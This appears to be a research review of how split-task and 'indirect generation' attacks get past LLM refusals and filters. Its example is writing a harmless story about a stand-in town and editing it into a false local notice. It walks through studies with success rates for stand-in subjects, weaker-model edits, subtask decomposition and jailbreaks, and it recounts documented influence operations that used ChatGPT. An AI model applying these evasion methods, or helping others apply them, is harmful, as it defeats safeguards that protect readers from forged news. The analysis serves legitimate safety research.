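In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) treat a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a permitted set $P$ and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. Their main theorem concerns filters that judge a text's meaning. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its output, and that the user may know how to reverse it. It also requires the filter to treat an encoded text the same way as the original.

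Under those assumptions, a filter is consistent only if it permits every text or none. If it permits some texts and forbids others, some of the forbidden texts can be paired with an equal number of permitted ones. This pairing is a reversible transformation, so any of the paired permitted texts might be a forbidden one in code. The filter must then forbid that text too, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted.

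Calling the Marrowby story an encoded version of the false Tarnwick notice is formally correct but stretches the idea of a code. A name swap is reversible, at least when the original text doesn't already contain the new name, so "change the town and the date" could be called the key. In the cipher case, the model produces forbidden content and then disguises it, so anyone with the key can recover that content from the answer. In the footbridge case, the model never had a claim about Tarnwick to disguise, and the false date comes entirely from the "key". By the same standard, a genuine news report from any town would be an encoded lie about some other town, so it seems more sensible to drop the standard than to treat all news reports as suspect.

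The paper's second argument fits much better. In what it calls a mosaic prompt, a user who wants a forbidden text $w$ (the paper's symbol, nothing to do with the facts above) obtains permitted pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in separate conversations and combines them according to a structure $S$:

$$w = S(\{e_1, \dots, e_n\}).$$

The filter gets each piece without the others and without $S$. Here the Marrowby story is the only piece, and $S$ is the instruction to replace two words.

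Glukhov and colleagues admit that mosaic prompts have a practical limit, because the user must already know $S$. Someone who asks a model for single letters and arranges them into a forbidden recipe must already have the recipe, so they learn nothing. This limit is serious if the worry is dangerous knowledge, but it hardly matters to the forger, who already knew what the false notice should claim and only wanted help writing it well.

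The same difference shows up more sharply in the follow-up work. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns from answers that are individually acceptable. Let $p_0$ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and $p_1$ the confidence afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

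$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

If confidence rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln 3.6$, or about 1.15. Because the logarithm is multiplied by $p_1$, a rise from 10% to 90% counts for much more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases.

In their experiment, a small model broke dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry into innocuous ones, put those to a larger model behind a filter, and used the answers to tackle the original question. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the average leakage on biology was 0.95, against 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, against 1.15 for the jailbreak, although an attack typically involved about six exchanges. The new method beat the jailbreak by a statistically significant margin in three of four comparisons. (The exception was Mistral on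 chemistry.)

To guarantee safety, a filter must limit the total leaked across all exchanges. In the paper's analysis, if each exchange can leak at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ exchanges can leak up to $k\varepsilon$, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. To keep the total small, the provider must make $\varepsilon$ very small. One mechanism does this by returning an empty answer at random some of the time. If the worst possible answer would leak ten times the allowed amount, the mechanism gives a real answer one time in ten, so an honest user gets a tenth of the usefulness. Under its definitions, the paper also proves more generally that a safe filter can remain useful only to the extent that what honest users want to know differs from what attackers want to know.

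Strictly calculated, the leakage in the footbridge case is zero. The forger is exactly as sure about the bridge after reading the Marrowby story as before, so $p_1 = p_0$ and the logarithm is zero. This attack would therefore get a perfect safety score, even though the measure was designed to catch what filters miss.

The general idea probably applies to prose too, though none of these papers proves it. The teacher and the forger both want a convincing local news story from the model, so a filter can't tell them apart by what they ask for. Bianchi and Zou make this point informally when they note that a provider who doesn't know the user's intent has to choose between answering, with some risk of misuse, and being less helpful to everyone. Researchers could also adapt the before-and-after method to compare how persuasive a forger's notice is with and without the model's help, which leakage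 doesn't measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come closest to describing this problem in *AI safety is not a model property*, which uses no mathematics. They argue that safety depends on the context in which people use a model, and that an adversary can withhold that context. One of their examples is a phishing email that asks its reader to open a link, as many normal emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

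Another of their examples is disinformation. Even a model that refused every request for false information could accurately summarise news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context separately. This is nearly indirect generation, except that the model writes something true rather than an invented story like the Marrowby one.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense for the model to refuse. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that the request doesn't show whether the subject consented. A developer can only refuse all such images or none. Many refuse them all, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, while a ban on emails would be hard to justify.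 The same reasoning seems right for invented news. A ban would stop forgers from getting the Marrowby story from that provider, but it would also stop teachers, satirists and novelists from getting the invented news they need.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it makes sense to intervene sometimes in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The footbridge example supports this. The model can refuse a request to say that the bridge cures colds, but the request for the original story gives it no reason to refuse.

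### What checking each request still achieves

Per-request checks are still useful despite these arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that aligning models is useless, and Glukhov and colleagues (2023) grant that machine-learning filters can make evasion harder. The refusal rates in *Hidden in Plain Sight* show how large an effect checks can have on people who ask directly. Some would-be forgers are impulsive or lazy, or don't know they can split the task, and a check can still stop them.

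For the others, the check adds the work of finding a stand-in and editing the result, though with text that extra cost is low.

The check may also help because refusing to write the direct version can leave more mistakes in the indirect one for a neighbour or fact-checker to find. A forger who could safely ask for a false story about Tarnwick might get one that names the right river, if the model had that information. A forger who has to ask about Marrowby instead gets the wrong river, the Orrin, and must notice and correct it. How much this helps depends on how many forgers give up after a refusal and how many miss the river, and none of these studies counted either.

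## Does splitting the task work better than asking for the false story outright?

The Tarnwick forger could have skipped Marrowby and asked a model for a story saying that the Tarnwick bridge opens on 10 May. Most models would probably write it, so starting with Marrowby would be unnecessary. Splitting the task helps only when the direct request tends to fail, as it might if the forger wanted a news report claiming that walking across the bridge cures colds.

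Even then, the split has to beat the direct request on average. Suppose a model agrees to a share $p$ of direct requests, and the forger can use a share $u$ of the stories that result. The success rate per attempt is

$$S_{\text{direct}} = p\,u.$$

A split attack needs the model to agree to the harmless request (share $p_1$), a model or person to make the edit (share $p_2$), and an edited story good enough to use (share $u'$):

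$$S_{\text{split}} = p_1\,p_2\,u'.$$

Models rarely refuse harmless requests, and a forger who edits by hand doesn't need a model to agree to the edits, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ can both be close to 1. Splitting the task then works better if $u'$ exceeds $pu$. If a model grants one direct request in ten and writes those stories well, splitting is better as long as more than one edited story in ten is usable.

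Bianchi and Zou published successes without counting failures, so their paper gives no estimate of $u'$. Six other studies each measure part of the comparison. Some measure $p$, how often models agree to write or rewrite false news. Others count finished results, but mostly for computer code, images and office software. None of the six gives a success rate for the exact attack, because none has a model write about a stand-in and then replaces the stand-in with the real subject.

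### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, sent ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) seven kinds of request, 100 times each, and counted the answers that weren't refusals. When asked openly for misinformation, ChatGPT answered 5 of the 100 requests that gave no further details and 9 of the 100 that named a subject area and a type, such as a rumour. But it answered all 300 requests to paraphrase a passage, rewrite one more convincingly, or expand a sentence into a news item.

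The supplied passages were already false, so this result isn't a 100% success rate for the editing step. Chen and Shu took the passages from collections of misinformation that people had written, and ChatGPT only had to restyle them. The result shows that ChatGPT would polish a false text if the request didn't mention that it was false. That helps a forger who already has a false text, but it isn't evidence that a model will add a false claim to a harmless one.

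One kind of request did start from a true article, and explicitly asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to turn it into misinformation. This worked in 87 of 100 attempts. Chen and Shu were surprised, because ChatGPT nearly always refused other requests containing the word "misinformation", so the word alone can't explain the refusals. Having a text to work on seems to have made ChatGPT much more likely to comply, although the requests differed in other ways too.

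The remaining kind of prompt was a plain request for a piece of news, with no mention of falsehood. ChatGPT always complied, and because it had no access to current events, it filled the stories with invented names, dates and quotations. Of the prompts in the study, this kind is the closest to the generation step of an indirect attack.

These figures include answers of any quality. To see how convincing the answers were, Chen and Shu recruited ten people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to label news items as factual or not. They caught 40.7% of the false items that people had written and a similar 38.4% of ChatGPT's paraphrases. They caught only 24.2% of the versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more convincing and 21.4% of those it had expanded from a sentence. The plain "news" was hardest to catch, at 9.6%.

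GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on false political news when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. It detected 48.6% of the human-written originals, 34.8% of the rewrites and 22.0% of the expansions.

Every item in these tests was false, so a person who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, and the low scores may partly reflect trusting readers. The drop in scores from originals to rewrites is better evidence, because the same ten people judged both and the claims came from the same collection. It suggests that a model's style helps a forger even when the model contributes none of the false content.

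### A strong model writes and a weaker one edits

Jones and colleagues counted usable results, and they did so for direct requests as well as split tasks. Their formal threat model describes an adversary with a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and the test for maliciousness, $r$. Before turn $n$, the adversary has a transcript of the models it has used, the prompts it sent and the outputs it got back:

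$$\tau = \{(m_1, x_1, o_1), \dots, (m_{n-1}, x_{n-1}, o_{n-1})\}.$$

The adversary is a function $A$ that picks the next prompt and the next model from this record:

$$A(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n).$$

It then receives the output $o_n = m_n(x_n)$. It wins if $r(o_n) = 1$ and otherwise tries again, up to $N$ rounds in total. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one model, this reduces to ordinary misuse of that model.

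Under this definition, an adversary who can already produce the malicious output would count as having misused any model that copied it out for them. Jones and colleagues therefore assume an adversary of limited ability. They consider this realistic when the adversary has to fix a strategy in advance so that it can run without a person, or when the models can produce things that no person could. Someone who wants to forge thousands of different notices fits the first situation, but someone forging a single 40-word notice fits neither very well.

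Two of the paper's experiments are structured like an indirect generation attack. In each, a strong model that refuses malicious requests produces a complete, harmless output, and a weaker, more compliant model then alters it.

In one experiment, on deliberately flawed programs, a Claude 3 model wrote a sound program and an open-weight model added the security hole. The other concerned images of nude adults, which OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refuses to make and Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open-weight model, makes badly. The researchers had DALL-E 3 produce an ordinary picture and a version of Stable Diffusion edit it. They used 100 descriptions of everyday activities, 100 of activities in unrealistic settings such as lunch in space, and 100 of yoga on a beach.

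Each experiment had two baselines. In the "single-shot" baseline, one model got the whole malicious request at once. In the other, the weaker model did both steps itself. This second baseline is needed to tell whether any improvement came from splitting the task or from using the stronger model. The table gives success rates for the image experiment, for three of the five weaker models in the program experiment, and for a third experiment on political tweets.

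| Task (weaker model + stronger model) | Weaker model, one request | Weaker model, split task | Both models, split task | Stronger model, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs (Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus) | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 0% |
| Flawed programs (Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Flawed programs (Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus) | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
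| Images, everyday activities (Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3) | 1% | 4% | 14% | 0% |
| Images, unrealistic settings (same pair) | 2% | 2% | 30% | 0% |
| Images, yoga (same pair) | 0% | 12% | 54% | 1% |
| Tweets aimed at one user (Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus) | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Tweets aimed at two users (same pair) | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% | 0% |

For the programs, splitting the task barely helped by itself. Llama 2 70B went from 2.0% to 3.3% when it wrote a sound program first and then altered it, and both Mistral models got worse. The improvement came from starting with Claude's program. On this evidence, an attacker who can only use one model has little reason to split the task.

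How much the stronger model adds also depends on how well the weaker one does alone. Llama 2 70B gained about 40 percentage points and Mixtral gained 6. When Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, wrote the sound program, Mixtral's success rate was 24.3%, slightly below its rate alone.

Splitting the task also works only if the editing model complies. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused 84% of the time, even when given a sound program written by Opus, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

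The refusal counts also include a fairly clean comparison between writing and editing. The instructions for the two tasks were nearly identical, except that the editing one came with a sound program attached. Llama 2 70B returned no program for 46% of the requests to write a flawed one from scratch, but for only 3% of the requests to add a flaw to a program it had written earlier. Other models changed much less. The 13-billion-parameter Llama went from 97% to 89%, and Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet refused everything both times. (The measure was crude. It counted any reply that didn't begin like a Python script as a refusal, so a chatty opening sentence was enough.)

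These experiments are the closest controlled analogues of indirect generation because the strong model's output is complete and harmless, a separate edit adds the harm, and the researchers also tested the direct request for comparison. They differ from the footbridge case in two ways, one making the attack harder and the other making it easier. Adding a working security hole is much harder than changing a date, so the editing model probably failed more often than it would with a news story. But Claude wrote exactly the program the adversary wanted, apart from the flaw, whereas a forger who uses a stand-in gets a story about the wrong town and has to find and remove references to the Orrin.

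### Simulated tweets and an automated judge

The tweet experiment is closer in subject but further away in method. The adversary wanted three tweets that a particular person would engage with and that would lower that person's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 simulated each person from a history of at least 39 tweets. The histories came from accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation, so the simulated users weren't copies of genuine people either.

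Mistral 7B made up three innocent tasks that also required drawing conclusions from somebody's tweets, Claude 3 Opus solved them, and Mistral used the solutions as examples when it wrote the harmful tweets. Nobody edited a harmless tweet into a harmful one. For a single user, splitting the task without Opus raised Mistral's success rate from 47.3% to 68.0%. Opus added another 3.7 points, which is about the size of the statistical error. Opus made a clearer difference when the same tweets had to work on two people.

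Jones and colleagues used the same approach for hacking scripts, where Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with help from Opus. In the tweet experiment, worked examples helped even when the weaker model had written them itself, but in the script experiment, Mixtral's success rate fell to 8.5% when it solved its own practice tasks.

Most of these scores depend on GPT-4's judgments. It read each program and decided whether the code would run and whether it contained the vulnerability. The researchers considered hiring security experts, but there were 12,000 outputs to label, and some of the researchers had trouble judging the code themselves. They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect every column about equally. That argument is reasonable for a jump from 3% to 43%, but less reassuring for Mixtral's 6-point difference. The image scores are more reliable because the researchers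 labelled the images by hand, in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

The experiments also don't show that splitting beats every other approach. The researchers added only mild jailbreaks to their direct requests, and they suspect that stronger ones would get past the frontier models' refusals on some of the tasks.

### Do newer models refuse to invent but agree to alter?

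GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B both complied far more often with requests to alter a supplied text than with requests to write a harmful one from scratch. Two benchmarks from 2026 that test newer models on false news don't support such a simple rule for models in general. If the rule did hold, an attacker could use one provider for both writing and editing, and the editing requests would rarely be refused.

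*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) contains about 300,000 instructions in 22 languages, with news from 34 countries and regions. Every instruction includes a genuine news article that the model must falsify for a financial, political, social or psychological purpose, so the benchmark tests only rewriting. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and presented each instruction in three ways: unchanged, with an added statement that the task was to produce fake news, and with one of five jailbreaks.

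GPT-5 complied with 51.2% of the instructions as written, 10.2% when the task was labeled as fake news, and 75.3% with a jailbreak. Claude 4's rates were 47.3%, 11.8% and 76.1%, respectively. The small Qwen3-4B had the highest rate of any model, 86.3% with jailbreaks.

The article was the same with and without the added statement, so the drop of about 40 points must come from naming the task. Even the unlabelled instructions told the model outright to introduce fabricated details. A request to change "Marrowby" to "Tarnwick" contains no such instruction, so models would presumably agree to it far more than half the time.

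Kaneko and colleagues suggest that developers have neglected fake news. They had GPT-5 sort the contents of seven existing safety datasets, and it put 0.33% of the items under fake news, 4.20% under toxic language and 3.87% under social bias.

They also reran some of Chen and Shu's prompts on the nine models. The paper gives the results as differences from its own jailbreak rates. If these are percentage points, GPT-5 complied with about 42% of open requests to invent misinformation and about 40% of requests to turn a supplied article into misinformation. The other eight models also complied slightly more often with requests to invent, by one or two points. Chen and Shu's earlier results for ChatGPT were different: it complied far more often when asked to alter an existing article.

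The gap between the compliance rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. By the same calculation, GPT-5 complied with only 43% of plain requests to write news, and it probably didn't refuse the rest as dangerous. The model judges may have counted replies such as "I can't look up today's news" as refusals.

*VEX-Bench* compares inventing and altering more directly, because both tasks cover the same 60 topics and the same seven models. Huang and colleagues tried seven published ways of getting a model to write misinformation, one of which was simply to ask. With that method, the models complied with 31.9% of requests to invent a misleading article but only 15.0% of requests to make a true one misleading. Averaged over the other six methods, the models complied with about 71% of requests to invent and 76% of requests to alter, but most of that difference came from a single method.

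| Models | Type of request | Agreed to produce it from nothing | Agreed to alter a supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Chen and Shu) | Open request for misinformation | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (Kaneko and colleagues) | Nearly the same wording | about 42% | about 40% |
| Seven newer models (Huang and colleagues) | Direct request for a misleading article | 32% | 15% |
| The same seven models | Six other methods, averaged | 71% | 76% |
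| Llama 2 70B (Jones and colleagues) | Program with a deliberate flaw | 54% | 97% |

One possible reason for the reversal in *VEX-Bench* is that a true article makes the dishonesty of the request more obvious. Another is that a model can answer a request to invent something without writing anything false. GPT-5.4 didn't refuse 63.3% of the direct requests to invent an article, but an AI agent with web search found support for 92.5% of the claims in the resulting articles. Many of the responses counted as successes were probably accurate articles that would be no use to a forger.

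In every row of the table, the request to alter a text was openly dishonest or asked for something plainly harmful. No row covers a request to replace one name with another. The table shows that supplying a text doesn't reliably make a newer model more likely to comply when the instruction itself is suspicious.

### Willing models and good writers

The averages in *VEX-Bench* also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 refused every direct request to invent a misleading article. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed to 78.3% of the requests, and the fact-checking agent found support for only 17% of the claims in its articles. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed to 61.7%, and the agent found support for 14% of its claims. An attacker satisfied with DeepSeek's or Grok's writing therefore has little need to generate a harmless story first and edit it.

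So the case for splitting the task depends on whether models that usually comply write worse false stories than models that refuse more often. *JailNewsBench* gives a rough measure of the difference. Kaneko and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 rate the harmfulness of false articles from 0 to 4 on eight criteria, including professional style, breadth of potential harm and persuasive force. Without a jailbreak or a fake-news label, Qwen3-4B complied with 69.2% of the instructions and its articles averaged 2.1. GPT-5 complied with 51.2% and averaged 2.9. A forger who could get GPT-5's writing with a small model's compliance rate might raise the average score by about 0.8, minus any loss from the editing.

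That figure is only a guide, partly because the three judges were also among the models under test. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human rankings of the articles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. According to the paper's abstract, models defended worse on English and American topics, but its results section reports the opposite.

Getting past a refusal with a jailbreak can reduce the quality of the article. GPT-5's articles averaged 3.3 on the rare occasions when it complied with an instruction labelled as fake news, and 2.6 when it was jailbroken. A harmless first request avoids this loss because there is no refusal to get past. Gemini 2.5's articles, however, scored slightly higher with a jailbreak than with the plain instructions.

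Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score their articles on five qualities that matter to a fact-checker deciding what to look at: how many checkable claims an article contains, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources appear, how well it imitates journalism, and how much work it would take to verify. They first calibrated the model against articles that two people had scored.

For six of the seven methods, altered articles appeared better sourced than invented ones because they kept the real institutions named in the original. They also looked easier to verify for six of the seven. A true story with an inserted claim should therefore appear better sourced than an invented story with a swapped name.

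*VEX-Bench* also hints at why stand-ins might work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced far fewer articles about health, politics, public safety and identity groups than about finance and the environment. If refusals depend on the subject, a forger can avoid some of them by changing the subject and changing it back later, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Splitting a request into rounds or subtasks

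While building the collection of false articles for *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang and colleagues found that the model often refused when they put everything into a single instruction. They report that refusals fell substantially when they asked first for a summary of three to five sentences and then for the full article.

The paper doesn't give the rates before and after splitting the task. The closest evidence is a quality check in which two researchers read 480 first drafts, 80 for each way of generating a story. They found 7 refusals, 7 articles with a disclaimer that they were fictional and 17 that corrected the false statement they were supposed to repeat, which together make up 6.5% of the sample. There is no matching count for single instructions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

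In several of the methods, the request for a summary already contained the false claim or asked the model to distort a true one, so these methods did not start with a harmless request. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, later revised the drafts, most of which came from the stronger GPT-5 mini. Jones and colleagues' experiments divided the work between a stronger and a weaker model in the same way, but here the drafts were already false when the weaker model received them. The collection includes articles that imitate the style of a published one, but none of its methods alters a finished true article.

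Splitting had its largest effect in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the benchmark of office-style tasks for AI agents, where it reduced refusals and increased the share of harmful tasks completed. Six of the seven agents completed at most 2.8% of the harmful tasks when given them whole, and between 42.7% and 68.3% when given them in parts. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused relatively few of the whole tasks and went from 15.7% to 32.0%. The researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts, so only the changes to files and databases carried over.

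A task counted as complete only if it passed every check. About three-quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a particular row had appeared in a database, so these scores depend less on a model's judgment than most of the other scores do. Most failures on split tasks happened because the agent made a mistake, and refusals accounted for no more than a third of any agent's failures. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

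Part of the jump comes from the choice of tasks. The researchers designed their tasks to split cleanly into harmless parts and to be too difficult for a weak model. They also tested three of the agents on 365 tasks from an earlier benchmark, which drew on collections not designed for splitting. On these, GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 32.6% to 48.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 31.8% to 44.7%. On the purpose-built tasks, both had risen from 0% to about 68%.

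As a control in the main experiment, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified not to refuse. It refused none of the 253 tasks but also completed none, so an attacker with only that model would have needed help from a better one. False news is different, because a small model can write a short news story even though it can't manage a chain of database and messaging operations. Asking for the whole task outright is therefore a better option for a forger than for these attackers.

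Only 6 of the 101 hand-written templates behind the benchmark's tasks concern social engineering, a category that covers disinformation, internal phishing, and framing a colleague. None of the tasks is to rewrite an article.

### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons are between conditions in the same experiment. Jones and colleagues tested every combination of models on the same 300 programming problems with the same judge, so the 3% and the 43% for Llama 2 70B can be compared directly. The same is true of Kaneko and colleagues' 51% and 10% for GPT-5, because only the label on the request changed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* gave each agent the same harmful goals whole and in parts. Huang and colleagues' figures for inventing and altering articles are nearly as comparable, since the topics, models and methods match, but only the altered articles started from a source.

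Comparing results across studies is much riskier, even when they all report "attack success", because they define it differently. Chen and Shu's 87% is how often ChatGPT didn't refuse. Jones and colleagues' 43% is how often GPT-4 classified a program as able to run and containing the right flaw, and the 68% for GPT-5 mini is how often every change to a simulated office had taken place, so ranking the three would be meaningless. A model that rarely refuses can also produce useless results, as GPT-5.4's mostly accurate "misinformation" suggests.

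These results also don't show that models became laxer between 2023, when ChatGPT answered 5% of open requests, and 2026, when seven newer models agreed to 32% of direct ones. The requests were worded differently, and the 32% is an average over models that ranged from 0% to 78%. The rerun of Chen and Shu's prompts comes closer to a fair test of change over time, but Kaneko and colleagues judged answers more strictly, discarding an answer if any of three models rejected it.

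The comparison with flawed programs is still the best available guide to which route would work better for a forger. It suggests that splitting the task helps only when the strong model refuses the direct request and the weaker model does the whole task badly but can and will make the edit. It is easy to find a weaker model that will edit a short news story, but such a model can often write the whole false story well enough too.

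## Do real propagandists and fake-news writers work this way, and does it help them?

Researchers chose the method in the experiments described so far, but a competition at Pennsylvania State University let participants choose their own. Over four weeks in spring 2024, 110 students and staff used language models to create 252 false news stories, with prizes of $200 to $500 for the best three. Participants had to describe how they made each story and explain why it was false. Wang and colleagues then sorted these descriptions by method.

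Most writers asked for something false from the start. For 46% of the stories, they gave the model a false statement to write about. One asked for a 500-word article about how scientists had discovered what dinosaurs really sounded like. For another 27%, they gave only a short instruction about topic or style. Others supplied existing news for the model to imitate (17%) or true facts for it to distort (12%). Wang and colleagues list no category for writing about a stand-in and changing the subject later. The writers mostly used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which apparently didn't refuse often enough to make them try such an indirect method.

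Many writers kept working on the text after the model's first answer. They refined 22% of the stories over several prompts, sometimes just by telling the model to make the story more believable. They revised 9% by hand and added true facts to 2%. Adding true facts to a false story is nearly the reverse of indirect generation. Revising by hand is closer to indirect generation, but the text these writers revised was already false.

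Another 84 people then each read nine of the false stories and nine genuine ones and tried to tell them apart without using the internet. Wang and colleagues also had three language models judge the false stories. The table covers the 189 false stories that had no pictures. Its rows overlap because writers often combined methods, and the story counts are inferred from the published percentages.

| What the writer did | Stories | Caught by people | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught by Llama 3.1 8B |
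|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a short, direct instruction | 59 | 68% | 63% | 75% | 46% |
| Refined the text over several prompts | 37 | 65% | 57% | 70% | 30% |
| Revised the text by hand | 13 | 38% | 77% | 85% | 23% |
| Added true facts afterwards | 2 or 4 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that revision by hand significantly deceives people but makes the stories easier for GPT-4o and Gemini to catch. That could be right, since Chen and Shu also found that models detect human-written misinformation more easily than machine-written misinformation. But people caught 5 of the 13 stories, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate, about 14% to 68%, includes the rates for both larger groups. The zeros in the last row mean each model missed two stories, or perhaps four.

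There is better evidence that human effort makes false stories harder for models to detect. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 300 false political stories from Chen and Shu's collection, which ChatGPT wrote with little guidance. GPT-4o caught 77% of those but only 60% of the competition's stories, while Llama caught 73% and 39%. The gap remained when they compared only political stories, but it might partly reflect differences between the models that wrote the two sets.

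Readers caught two-thirds of the false local news stories, while GPT-4o caught 29%. Many of those stories were about the area where the readers studied. The Tarnwick forger has the same problem, because the false date is meant for the people most likely to know the river's name.

### A refused plan and a polished report

Professional propagandists don't publish their methods, so much of the evidence about them comes from companies that catch them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case most like an indirect generation attack. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, and later became prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments about her, accusing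 her of far-right leanings, and sending complaints to politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed the structure of the original plan but left out the part about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI mentions no refusal this time, and says the user had ChatGPT edit other reports on what the user called "cyber special operations".

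So a user who couldn't get help creating something harmful could apparently get help editing a text about it. That is the only resemblance to indirect generation. The status report was an internal document, and polishing it didn't mislead anybody in Japan. The campaign's public material already existed, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced any of it. The forger in the footbridge case, by contrast, needs the model's prose for the deception itself.

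The editing request also exposed the campaign, because the status report named a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators could search for. They found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, starting in late October. If a forger asked only for a story about Marrowby, investigators would have no similar term to search for.

### Articles that changed after the model wrote them

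The same report describes two operations in which somebody altered ChatGPT's text before publication. In one, which OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user probably in Russia generated long commentaries on African politics. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed academic. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. Somebody removed the long dashes from one article before a Ghanaian site published it, which left the text garbled.

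The other operation, "Trolling Stone", defended a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. It used ChatGPT to translate articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish, and the dashes were also removed from at least one of them before publication. These edits hid the model's role in the writing, like the scam network's edits described in OpenAI's 2025 report. They didn't change the articles' claims, which were already slanted.

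Users did some of the more substantial editing inside ChatGPT. The "No Bell" user pasted in corrections and detailed feedback in Russian, which they attributed to their manager. In "Trolling Stone", a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT edit an article apparently refuting *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of the case. The article appeared the next day under a Spanish-sounding byline, and other accounts in the operation cited it in comments on the magazine's social media posts. OpenAI could connect the edit to the published article because it had the text and the date of the edit.

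"Trolling Stone" also used harmless text that needed no editing. Its users generated short articles about general news in Argentina and put them on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets. Some of those pages then carried the articles about the alleged cult leader. The ordinary news presumably made the pages look genuine. This is a kind of decomposition, but the harmless parts stay harmless and the reader is misled about who is publishing them.

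According to a 2024 news report reposted by Vulners, a computer security database, the Russian network Doppelganger used OpenAI's models to translate and edit articles for its fake websites. Its operators, too, started with text that already served their purpose.

### Borrowed pictures, copied papers and invented journalists

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group used ChatGPT to edit generic pictures about the electricity market, adding text that supported the message that ordinary Americans were subsidising AI data centres. This is close to the editing step of an indirect attack, but done to a picture instead of a story. OpenAI doesn't say that a model made the original pictures.

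The same group asked for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and accounts on X posted the results next to links to genuine news. People honestly disagree about whether data centres raise household bills. Much of the deception was that the operators posed as Americans, which fact-checking the comments would not have revealed. Both groups also had ChatGPT edit their work reports.

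A campaign that OpenAI exposed in August used something more like a name swap, without a language model. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a website full of research. OpenAI's investigators checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

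The operators therefore had fluent, harmless text to start with, and changing one name made it misleading. They got the text by copying it, which cost them nothing and involved no request that a provider could refuse. ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the site. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes the operation as having used ChatGPT to build the institute, complete with papers and an index of countries' sovereignty. OpenAI's own account gives the model a much smaller part, since neither the articles nor the country reports came from its models. (Some of the articles look like machine translations from a Slavic language, so other software may have helped.)

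OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases in October. In one, the operators of an Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered long articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, to small and midsize publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare the pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished.

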